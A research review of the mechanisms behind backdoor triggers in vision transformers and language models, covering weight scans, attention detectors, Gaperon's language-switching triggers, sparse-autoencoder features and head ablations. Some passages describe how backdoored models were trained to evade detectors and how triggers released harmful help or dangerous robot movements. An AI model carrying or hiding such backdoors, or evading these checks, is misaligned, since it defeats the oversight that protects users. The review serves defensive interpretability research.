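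Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tile contains. A subtle distributed trigger leaves similar traces everywhere, so the network can detect it in each tile separately. A fixed pattern looks different from tile to tile, so the network has to learn what to look for at each position and then combine the results. The area a trigger covers doesn't explain the timing, because the blended cartoon covers the whole picture, as the warp does, but arrives late along with the patches.

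However, the late triggers are also the visible ones. A wave like the one Barni and colleagues used would help separate the two explanations, because it is fixed but repeats across the picture. Karayalçin and colleagues left out the most similar trigger available, a low-frequency pattern, because it succeeded on fewer than 5% of images.

The direction for all tokens shows the opposite trend. For fixed triggers it works best in the earliest layers, while for triggers that change with the host it reaches full strength only later, if at all. The network's first step multiplies the pixels of each tile by a fixed matrix. If a trigger adds the same pattern to every image, adding its average effect right after that step is the same as adding the pattern to the image. Success in the earliest layers therefore only confirms that the trigger works. A warp changes every image differently, so its average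 effect in the first layers may not resemble its effect on any single image. When one direction starts to work several layers in, the network has apparently turned these different changes into a common signal.

The contrast also held in two other transformer designs, DeiT and Swin, which Karayalçin and colleagues trained with a patch and with a warp. In both, the patch could control the classification through the summary vector only in the last few layers, while the warp could do so from around the middle. (Swin has no summary token, so they used the average over all tokens.)

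### Adversarial perturbations and the planted direction

If training has built a route to the target class, a perturbation computed against the trained network might use it too. To test this, Karayalçin and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps that increase the network's error. They took five steps from unmarked images, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels in total, and recorded how the summary token's activation changed. They then computed the cosine similarity between this change and the trigger direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

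The table shows three of the CIFAR-100 networks, with the trigger on 5% of the training images.

| Trigger | Perturbed images that got the target class | Similarity in layer 6, those images | Similarity in layer 6, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color reduction | 31% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Warp | 2% | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Patch | 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For the warp and the color reduction, the perturbations that ended in the target class moved the activation along the planted direction by the middle of the network. For the patch, the movement's similarity to that direction rose only in the last layers, to 0.27, where any image that the network assigns to the target class should move that way. This makes sense because a change of 8 brightness levels can imitate a faint trigger but not a bright patch.

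Whether a perturbation activates the planted route also varies a lot between networks. With SSBA applied to 10% of the training images, 2 of 3,200 perturbed images reached the target class on CIFAR-100, compared with 2,224 of 3,200 on Tiny-ImageNet. When SSBA was applied to 5% of the Tiny-ImageNet training images, the number fell to 123. So other signals do not necessarily activate a planted route.

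For most triggers, 15 perturbation steps returned about a fifth to a third of marked images to their original class. The activations moved strongly against the trigger direction in the later layers, and nearly as strongly when the image ended up in another wrong class. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the perturbation has to reverse the trigger feature, which would explain why earlier work needed more steps to change the answer on marked images. The middle layers are better evidence for this than the last layers, where any move away from the target class would probably look similar. For images that regained their label, the similarity between the activation change and the trigger direction was already −0.58 in layer 5 for the warp, while for the patch it was 0.00 in that layer and reached −0.64 only in layer 9.

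### Looking for the route in the weights

All of these experiments require the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, without any images. The last step of the network has a readout vector cᵢ for each class i, and the class scores high when the summary token points along it. An early layer normally has little reason to write directly toward one class. If it does, the network may contain a shortcut. For each class, the scan counts the large entries in the first n layers:

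sᵢ = number of entries of |cᵢᵀW| above a threshold t

It then compares the highest score with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

A value of Z above 3 counts as a sign of a backdoor, with the top class as the suspected target. The scan takes about a minute per network. It easily finds the color reduction and, under many choices of n and t, the warp. Detection of SSBA is borderline and depends more on those choices, and the scan misses patches completely. This fits the layer-by-layer results, since a patch reaches the summary token too late to leave a trace in the early weights. The scan is therefore most useful against the triggers that are hardest to see, but a clean result doesn't rule out a patch. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the training could evade the scan fairly easily.

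### Trigger or target class?

A direction that turns the target class on and off could represent the trigger or the class itself. The two are hard to tell apart in the late layers, because the network is already moving nearly every marked image toward the target class, and r includes that change. Karayalçin and colleagues note that subtracting the direction in these layers might stop the network from ever predicting the target class. The attack success rate would then fall to zero for a trivial reason.

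If the edit removes only the trigger, the network should still recognize genuine images of the target class. The study's appendix reports a recall figure, evidently the share of these images that the network classifies correctly. In the table, the trigger was on 5% of the training images for CIFAR-100 and 10% for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network | Attack success before and after the edit | Target-class images recognized before and after |
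|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TrojanNN patch | 99.7%, 0.0% | 90%, 0% |
| CIFAR-100, warp | 75.8%, 0.0% | 75%, 14% |
| CIFAR-100, color reduction | 98.2%, 0.0% | 73%, 38% |
| CIFAR-100, SSBA | 98.0%, 0.1% | 89%, 74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TrojanNN patch | 99.8%, 0.8% | 92%, 88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, warp | 99.5%, 0.7% | 94%, 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 99.3%, 0.1% | 94%, 90% |

In the first network, the edit removed the target class along with the trigger. Average clean accuracy barely shows this, because losing one class out of 100 lowers it by only about one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, the edit stopped the same kind of patch from working but left the target class almost intact, so the direction there mostly represents the trigger. The warp is in between, which agrees with the weight scan. The scan detects the warp because early layers write it toward the target's readout vector.

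After the edit left the first network unable to recognize the target class, 55.7% of its marked images went back to their true class. The simplest explanation is that the host's evidence had survived to the logits, where the true class often ranked second behind the target. The trigger would then have outscored the host's evidence without erasing it. This is only suggestive, because the edit may have changed other things too, but success rates alone could not have provided this evidence.

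### What control over the output can prove

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention along a direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The trigger changes the first from 0 to 2, but later layers don't use it. The output depends on the second, which the trigger doesn't change. Patching the whole activation turns (0, 0) into (2, 0), and the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal between the two coordinates turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), the part of (2, 0) that lies along the diagonal. The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. An experimenter could easily mistake the diagonal for the direction that carries the trigger.

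*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching along a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. If the direction has the larger effect, the network does not produce all of that effect by itself. But passing this check doesn't prove the direction is the right one, because the check only measures the size of the effect.

The trigger direction in image transformers is less prone to this problem than a direction found by an optimizer, because it is the average change that the trigger causes. In the example, it would be (2, 0), and adding it would correctly have no effect.

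Still, steering can't show that r is the only direction with this effect. In experiments on two language models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that clearly different vectors changed the models' behavior in the same way. The weight edit is stronger evidence than steering, because a trigger that could act through several independent directions should still work after one is removed. On the Tiny-ImageNet patch, where the edit also left the target class intact, it supports the claim that the backdoor depends on r.

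That is part of an explanation, but it leaves out how the network recognizes the pattern and which components produce the direction. It also doesn't explain why the same trigger fails on some hosts, because the averaging removes most of what is specific to them.

### What attention maps add

Only attention moves information between tiles, so it is an obvious place to look for how the trigger's influence spreads. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), gradient-weighted attention maps highlighted a patch trigger in transformers, while the corresponding maps for convolutional networks did not. Covering the highlighted region greatly reduced attack success in the transformers. This difference between the two designs may not be general, however. In 2023 experiments by Abad and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps shifted to the trigger in three convolutional designs and spread over the whole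 image in the fourth, AlexNet.

More recently, *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured attention head by head, using two scores for how the summary token divides its attention among the tiles. The first is the average cosine similarity between the heads of a layer, which is high when they all attend to the same tiles. The second is the variance across heads of the entropy of each head's attention, which is high when some heads focus on a few tiles and others spread their attention over many. This is the same entropy measure that STRIP applies to class probabilities, but computed with natural logarithms.

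If two heads both divide their attention equally among the same 4 of 196 tiles, their similarity is 1 and the variance of their entropies is 0. If one of them instead spreads its attention evenly over all 196 tiles, the similarity falls to 0.14, and the entropies are 1.39 and 5.28, with a variance of 3.8.

An image counts as suspicious if either score, at its highest layer, is more than three standard deviations above that score's average on a small set of unrelated clean images. The table shows the share of marked images that each score detected.

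| Attack | Form of trigger | Similarity only | Variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 80% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 90% |
| TrojViT | Patches | 90% | 44% |
| BadVision | Blended over the whole image | 0% | 96% |

Nearly all heads attend to the same place when the trigger is a patch, whereas with the blended trigger some heads spread their attention over nearly all the tiles and others concentrate on a few. This is much better evidence for "attention hijacking" than the maps Huang and colleagues presented with their masking test, and it is another difference between localized and diffuse signals. But the comparison includes only one blended trigger, and that trigger was in a different model from the patches.

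TrojViT's backdoor is entirely in the final classification step, and the layers that compute attention are unmodified. Its patch still captured attention in 90% of cases because the attackers had optimized it to do so. Captured attention therefore doesn't show that training put a backdoor in those layers, since an adversarial patch on a network with no backdoor could just as well cause it.

Huang and colleagues also trained backdoored models to keep both scores low. The attack success rate then fell from nearly 100% to 15% for BadCLIP and from 99% to 11% for BadVision. BadViT's attack still worked every time, but the model's accuracy on unmarked images dropped from 83% to 41%. Huang and colleagues call the two patterns "unavoidable fingerprints", which goes further than the evidence, because when they penalized only the variance score for BadVision, the trigger still worked on 35% of images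 and the detector caught none of them.

The evidence from robots is weaker. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements, using objects such as a checkerboard or a red bottle cap to trigger dangerous movements. They report that attention looks normal in the shallow layers but moves to the trigger in the deep ones, which they call "deep-layer attention grabbing". They support this with heatmaps and a two-dimensional plot of the activations, but don't report how much attention goes to the trigger.

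Their defense finds suspicious tiles using two cues: unusually high attention in the deeper layers, and final activations far from those of clean images. It then masks the tiles and has another network fill in the gap. They scored the defense out of 100, averaging normal performance and resistance to the trigger. When they tested one cue alone, a random choice of a tenth of the tiles replaced the other. The defense scored 87.5 with both cues, 78.8 with only the activation cue, and 57.5 with only attention, not far above the undefended model's 47. Attention helped, but by itself it was a poor guide to the trigger. Because the defense works by erasing part of the picture, its success confirms where the trigger is but doesn't show that attention carries the trigger's effect.

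*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the route by which an overlaid signal reaches the decision. The networks it studied list the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, such as "man riding horse". A small green patch near the lower left corner makes the network give the relation "in front of" for pairs whose second object is a car, and largely leaves other relations unchanged. The patch has its intended effect only on pictures with a car, so the host image still matters. The patch can also be far from the car, so information about it has to travel across the image.

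These networks have a vector for each object and a global vector that draws on the whole picture. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the global vector's attention fell on the area of the patch, averaged across 1,000 images.

| Network and layer | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, last layer | 0.17% | 7.7% |
| RelationFormer, second-to-last layer | 0.44% | 15.3% |
| RelationFormer, last layer | 0.63% | 0.57% |

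A low share of attention in one layer is not evidence that a signal has no influence. In RelationFormer's last layer, little of the backdoored model's attention went to the patch, probably because the global vector already contained the patch's information. Even in the second-to-last layer, about 85% of the attention went elsewhere, so the share is also a poor measure of how much the patch affects the answer.

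Chang and colleagues measured that effect by running the backdoored model on a picture with the patch, but replacing the global vector with the one from the same picture without it. Attack success, after subtracting false activations on unmarked images, fell from 59.0% and 43.3% to 0 in two versions of OvSGTR, and from 43.8% to 1.0% in RelationFormer. Performance on the other relations stayed about the same or improved. The diagonal illusion doesn't arise because they replaced the whole vector with one that the network itself computes. When they mixed the two vectors, the attack weakened steadily as the share of the clean one grew. In RelationFormer, replacing the vector layer by layer had its clearest effect once the swap included the fifth layer, which matches the attention figures.

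They then kept the patch out of the global vector during training as well. One version of OvSGTR hardly learned the backdoor, and the other learned it but had much worse normal performance. RelationFormer learned it about as well as before. The object vectors can evidently carry the trigger too when the global vector can't carry it during training, even though the normally trained RelationFormer relied almost entirely on the global vector.

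## What happens inside language models

The most complete account of a trigger inside a language model comes from three 2026 studies of the Gaperon models. Besides the Latin phrase that switches English text to French, these models respond to a second one that switches it to German. The studies traced both phrases through the models, first examining whole attention heads, then the path of the signal, and then single features.

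Gaperon suits this work because its triggers are harmless and a program can easily identify the output language. Gaperon also learned the trigger phrases during pre-training, the long initial training on general text. Most other experiments add a trigger to a finished model by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

The main omission is that the models' triggers don't produce harmful responses. Gaperon readily writes French when the context calls for it, whereas a dangerous trigger would have to release behavior that safety training normally suppresses, and might do so through a different mechanism. The German results are harder to interpret because German makes up less than 1% of the training text. The three studies also share most of their authors, some of whom helped develop Gaperon, so they aren't independent confirmation of one another.

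### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026) tested models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For each trigger, the researchers invented ten fake Latin phrases that matched the trigger's token count in each word. They patched activations from runs with the trigger into runs with a fake phrase, and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

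Layer-by-layer patching showed that information about the trigger collected at the trigger's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model, this happened within the first four to seven layers. The one exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information first appeared at a middle token and moved to the last token around layer 12.

The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect. They made a second ranking without any trigger by comparing French contexts with English ones, each followed by a French continuation. They compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' intersection by the size of their union, like the overlap score for saliency maps. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same.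 In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger and the ordinary language shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

However, an overlap greater than chance is easy to get here, because both rankings score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French continuation. A head that promotes French words just before the output could appear in both rankings regardless of how the network came to choose French. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger ultimately acts through the heads the network normally uses to produce French, but weaker evidence about how it reaches them. Those heads evidently did not arise from the triggers, because Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, rely on many of the same ones.

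The most strongly shared head's output also differs between the trigger and ordinary text in the same language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, its average output with the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to its average output in an ordinary French context. Across the three models and two languages, this similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

Removing the shared heads (ablation) had mixed effects on perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the actual continuation less likely. For German, perplexity rose more than when the researchers removed random heads. For French, it hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models developed backup routes to French because they were trained on so much of it. That may be right, but the result also means that the French trigger can work without the heads it shares with ordinary French.

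### The path through one model

Kulumba and colleagues (May 2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. They used the recovery score described earlier, which is 100% when patching restores the trigger's full effect.

One experiment restored the residual stream at the last trigger token, one layer at a time, and recovery rose gradually across layers 3 to 7. Restoring all nine trigger tokens gave nearly 100% recovery from the earliest layers. The information is therefore already spread across the tokens in those layers, and attention has to combine it at the last one.

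None of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect alone, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. That leaves at least three quarters of the effect unexplained, although Kulumba and colleagues describe the process as spread over about ten heads. The unexplained part may come from many weaker heads, or from heads that only have an effect together and so don't stand out when tested one at a time.

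The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. They propose that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then add the words to the residual stream. Since addition gives the same sum in any order, most rearrangements of the words would still work. However, addition alone can't explain why full reversal weakened the trigger.

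The estimate of when the trigger information comes together depends partly on how the experimenters removed the trigger. Replacing its tokens with random noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments and other nonsense in six of ten test cases. When they used common English words instead, restoring layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with noise. The information therefore seems to come together earlier than the noise experiments suggest, which agrees better with the comparison of real and fake phrases. That comparison put the process at 7.5% to 12.5% of this model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. At later layers, the two removal methods gave nearly the same results.

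### A signal that language probes miss

After these early layers, the signal stays at the last trigger token. To examine it there, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that labels an activation as French or English. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer. With the trigger present, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer.

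Yet the signal was present throughout. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at that token with the stream from a run without the trigger, about 95% of the trigger's effect disappeared, whichever layer they chose. This is almost guaranteed for the last layers, because the model computes its next word from that stream. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because later attention heads could have rebuilt the signal from the other Latin tokens but evidently did so very little.

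Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes miss the signal. The researchers calculated the natural direction by averaging the differences between 30 pairs of French and English sentences, but the pairs agree on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest for the probes to detect, have no stable direction to compare it with.

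The probes may also have learned to recognize the language of the text so far rather than the language the model will produce next. Their training set doesn't separate the two, since its French sentences are French up to the point of measurement and would ordinarily continue in French. A triggered text is English up to the trigger and French only afterwards. A probe that recognizes the language of the text so far would therefore classify it as English, and that result wouldn't mean that anything is hidden. English requests for a French translation could show which language the probes track, since they also combine English input with French output.

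A probe trained to detect the trigger instead of French might well find it. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from two other language models, with and without a trigger. The classifiers identified the triggered inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onward. Most of them worked well on neighboring layers but not on distant ones until after layer 17, so the form of the signal changes across layers. A probe may therefore miss a signal that is present in the network because of how the probe was trained.

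In Gaperon, the last step turns the signal into logits for French tokens. The feed-forward network in the final layer recovered 62% of the effect on its own. Attention in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22%, but this varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off did not reliably stop the trigger from working. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some of the attention heads in that layer may respond strongly only to certain prompts, though they did not identify which. This is one of the few signs in these studies that the host prompt affects the mechanism.

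### Features that detect and features that control

Replacing a whole residual stream stops the trigger but can also make the model produce nonsense. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, therefore looked for smaller parts of the signal that they could change separately. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is its strength, and b is a constant. At any one time, hⱼ is zero for nearly all features. The sum x̂ approximates x.

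To find features that detect the trigger, they compared its last token in 5,000 prompts with the tokens of ordinary translation requests and pre-training documents. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The precision P is the share of the feature's activations that occur on the trigger. The recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. F1 is 1 if the feature is active on every trigger and nowhere else.

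They then tested in two ways whether the selected features control the model's output. For ablation, they replaced x with x̂ and set as many as ten of the selected features to zero. The baseline was x̂ with all its features intact, because the approximation alone can disable a trigger. For steering, they added a multiple of one feature's direction to English prompts without the trigger. A program identified the language of the continuations of 100 prompts.

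The table shows five autoencoder results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The last three columns give the share of continuations in the trigger's target language.

| Trigger and location | F1 of best detector | Steering without trigger | Trigger, features intact | Trigger, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French, feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
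| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

The detectors in the attention and feed-forward outputs were perfect, but removing them had no effect. This makes sense if the residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15. The attention output only adds to that stream, so blocking a feature there leaves what earlier layers wrote. Removing features from the stream itself stopped both triggers. In the French case, 89% of the continuations were then English, so the ablation restored the expected language rather than just breaking the output. Removing just one of these features lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for the whole set.

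A perfect F1 also may not show that a feature is specific to the trigger. The comparison texts did not include fake Latin phrases like those in the head experiments, so a feature that responds to any unusual Latin phrase could score almost as well. In the residual-stream autoencoder in the table, the same feature is the best detector for both French and German, so it can't determine the output language by itself. Similar sharing occurred in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model that had suitable features for both triggers, but in none of the 10 such layers of the smallest model.

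The steering results are less consistent than the ablation results. Antoun and colleagues trained four residual-stream autoencoders with different settings on this layer and the same data. One contained a feature that steered 89% of continuations into French, while the best rate for the other three was 4%.

They attribute the failure to steer into German to the small amount of German in the training data. But they also found a residual-stream feature, in an autoencoder trained on text without triggers, that steered 93% of English prompts into German. Their explanation is therefore doubtful, since the model can switch to German when the right direction is added. The features that respond to the German trigger are probably different from the ones that lead to German output. Similarly, a feature that steers a prompt into French could be an ordinary French feature rather than part of the trigger's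 path. Ablating the feature on triggered prompts is a better test of whether it belongs to that path.

### High attribution without control

The last layer has features that look important by attribution but give no control over the output. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its strength by its gradient:

Aⱼ = hⱼ ∂M/∂hⱼ

M is the sum of the logits of a set of French tokens minus the sum for a few common English words. Each feature's score estimates how much M would fall if the feature were removed. A selected feature counted as a "driver" if its score was among the 20 largest on at least half of 50 triggered prompts.

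After the last layer of the 8-billion model, three selected features met this standard.

| Feature's F1 | Prompts on which it ranked in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 92% |
| 0.29 | 92% |
| 0.09 | 68% |

Steering with any one of the three produced French on at most 3% of prompts. Removing all three raised the French rate under the trigger from 71% to 77%, the opposite of the expected effect, though the increase may be due to chance.

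The first of these features had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, and it mainly promoted common French function words. Antoun and colleagues interpret such features as traces of a choice the model has already made in response to the trigger. By this point, many features support French at once.

This can happen even if the attribution scores are accurate. Only a rescaling step and a fixed matrix come between these features and the logits, so the gradient should estimate their effect on M quite well. Each feature probably raised the French logits, but by too little to decide between the languages. If the French logits lead by 6 points and a feature contributes 0.5, removing it leaves French ahead by 5.5. Ranking in the top 20 doesn't show how large a feature's contribution is compared with the lead.

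The "driver" label was also too broad. It applied to 105 of the 130 selected features across all layers of both models, so it did little to separate features that control the output from those that accompany it. A ranking would be more useful if it compared each score with the lead that the intervention has to overcome. An experimenter would still have to remove the feature to check, because other features might make up for its loss.

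The same gap can appear between the intermediate results researchers read from a model and its final output. In 2026 work on models that reason in activations instead of written words, researchers decoded the right answer at each step, but the final output was wrong.

### Shared machinery and a separate signal

Two conclusions about the trigger seem to conflict but mostly concern different things: that it takes over existing language circuits, and that its signal travels in a separate subspace. The first is based on the overlap in attention heads, which shows which components help to produce French words. The second concerns the numbers in the residual stream, and one head can respond to several directions in that stream. The trigger could therefore have its own internal signal and still use the ordinary heads.

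They also concern different stages of processing. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the network, and the three clearest matches with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30. By then, the signal has been present at the last trigger token for about 20 layers.

The autoencoder results support this division. At layer 15, the best features separate the trigger from ordinary translation requests, although both lead to a change of language, so the model's state there is more specific than a general instruction to write in another language. At layer 31, the selected features are common French ones with low precision. This is consistent with the trigger having its own representation in the middle of the network and using the model's normal process for producing French near the end.

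The remaining disagreement is that Kulumba and colleagues found little positive contribution from layers 8 to 30 apart from the attention in layer 17, while the head experiments found important heads in layers 27 and 30. The head experiments inserted each head's average activation and measured the probability of a single continuation, whereas Kulumba and colleagues inserted activations from individual runs and measured the average logits of a fixed set of words. Either difference could change which heads seem important.

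A direct test would remove the trigger features at layer 15 and check whether the shared heads in layers 27 and 30 still produce their French output. If the output stops, those heads depend on the trigger's own signal; otherwise, the trigger must also reach them by another path. None of the three studies reports this experiment.

### Concentrated and distributed mechanisms

Other triggers seem to depend on far fewer components than the one in Gaperon. The best-known example is from *Backdoor Attribution*, in which Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters, to respond to three kinds of trigger. To rank the attention heads, they replaced each head's activation on an ordinary input with its average over triggered inputs and measured how much more probable the trained response became. Replacing the activation of one head in layer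 30 of Llama-2 raised the per-token probability of a fixed refusal by about 20%, while replacing those of most other heads had almost no effect.

They then removed the highest-ranked heads from runs with the trigger. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The table shows attack success rates, with the vector at whichever layer worked best.

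| Model | Trained response | No change | 8 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 95% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama-2 | Help with harmful requests | 76% | 12% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news category | 92% | 85% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 88% | 91% | 25% |
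| Qwen2.5 | Help with harmful requests | 79% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the attention heads reduces the success rate by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), a version for a 2026 conference, repeats this claim, but it is true in only two of the six cases. Removing eight heads had a large effect in just one case, so "a few heads" describes that trigger much better than the other five.

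The vector usually worked better than removing the heads, and it worked best in the early and middle layers. In Llama-2, it had almost no effect after layer 27. This resembles the result in Gaperon, where features in the middle of the residual stream gave control but those at the end did not.

These success rates also overstate how well the interventions restored the models. In the fixed-refusal experiments, an attack counted as successful only if the output contained one exact sentence. An independent replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, used another language model to classify each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. After 32 heads were removed, Llama-2 produced the exact sentence on about 65% of triggered prompts but refused on about 99%. Many of the other refusals began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

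The vector did better, but it too changed the wording more than the behavior. At the best layer for answer quality, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30% of triggered prompts, compared with 66% without a trigger. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 was best at preventing the exact sentence, but nearly 70% of the answers were then a slightly different refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. An intervention can thus stop a trigger from producing one particular sentence without stopping the refusal that the sentence expresses.

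Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, found a more convincing case of concentration. They trained an on/off switch for each neuron, defined as one output of a weight matrix, to disable a known trigger while preserving normal behavior. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, turning off 0.42% of the neurons lowered the success rate of a refusal trigger from 100% to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. Scores on a mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The answers to triggered questions also became much more similar to the reference answers, so the model did more than avoid a fixed refusal sentence.

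These 0.42% of neurons may be only part of the mechanism, because if a signal has to pass through several stages, cutting it at one stage is enough to stop it. When the researchers looked for a set of neurons that could produce the refusal with the rest switched off, they needed about 1.7% in Llama-3.1 and 6.8% in Qwen3. These sets are still small, but they show that the number of parts needed to stop a trigger is a poor estimate of the number that take part in it.

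The result can also depend on how an experimenter disables a head. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a head spread its attention evenly over the text so far instead of removing its output. They used Qwen2.5 and the trigger "Current year 2024", nearly the same phrase as in Yu and colleagues' refusal experiment on that model. Disabling a single head in the most sensitive layer cut the trigger's success by about 40%, whereas Yu and colleagues removed one or two heads with no effect. The method may not be the only reason for this difference, because the models had learned different responses. However, a head that spreads its attention evenly still sends a mixture of irrelevant information onward, which may disrupt other parts of the network.

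Lin and colleagues also planted two new triggers in models that already had one. In the last layer, activations for the old and new triggers formed a common cluster. The new training is a simpler explanation for this cluster than a shared mechanism. It tended to make the old trigger produce the new triggers' response, and inputs that lead to the same response should have similar activations just before the output. It also included a term that pulled the two new triggers together in that layer. In the middle layers, the triggers followed different and less regular patterns.

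The sensitive heads also shifted from layer 18 to layer 4. Disabling one head in layer 4 cut the old trigger's success by 94% on average. Further training can therefore move a mechanism and make it more concentrated, even when the trigger phrase stays the same.

Attention patterns alone don't show how concentrated a mechanism is. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce very consistent patterns in certain heads across several models, much as patches do in image transformers. But a head can have an unusual pattern without affecting the output. In Gaperon, for example, detectors in the attention outputs are perfectly accurate but have no effect on the model's output.

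The Gaperon trigger is distributed across many heads as they assemble it, with none contributing more than about 3%. Once assembled, it is concentrated at a single token, and one feature at layer 15 accounts for most of what ablation can remove. Comparing the number of heads in Gaperon with the number of neurons in Llama-3.1 is therefore a poor way to judge which trigger is more concentrated.

The training stage may still make a real difference. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, as in the experiments that found a few important heads or neurons, changes a finished model only slightly and might favor a compact shortcut. In pre-training, the model learns the trigger along with everything else. But the experiments also differ in trigger length, trained response and intervention method. Testing whether the training stage is responsible would require planting the same phrase and response in the same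 model, once during pre-training and once by fine-tuning, and measuring both with the same method.

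## Signals the network was never trained to recognize

A signal that nobody planted can also change a network's answer. Training gave the network no reason to build a detector for such a signal, so the signal has to act through features the network learned for other purposes. Explaining the decision requires finding out which features these are and how the signal activates them.

### Adversarial perturbations as real evidence

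An adversarial perturbation is usually too faint for people to see. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the same perturbation often misleads several networks. This suggests that perturbations don't only exploit random flaws, which should differ between separately trained networks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the effect to non-robust features. These are patterns that help to predict the class of an ordinary image, but a tiny change to the image can make them indicate the wrong class. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst possible change to every image within a fixed size limit. Suppose the average is 0.3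 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average is −0.2 and it favors the wrong class.

To test this, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

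| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a class that depends on the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the lowest accuracy but is the most convincing result. If every dog image is perturbed toward "cat" and labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible content will call real dogs cats. A network trained on these images can do well on ordinary ones only by learning from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible content that the perturbation changed.

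The 2023 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Features don't have to meet that standard to explain a changed decision, because a feature can mislead a classifier even if it is useful only for that classifier's task.

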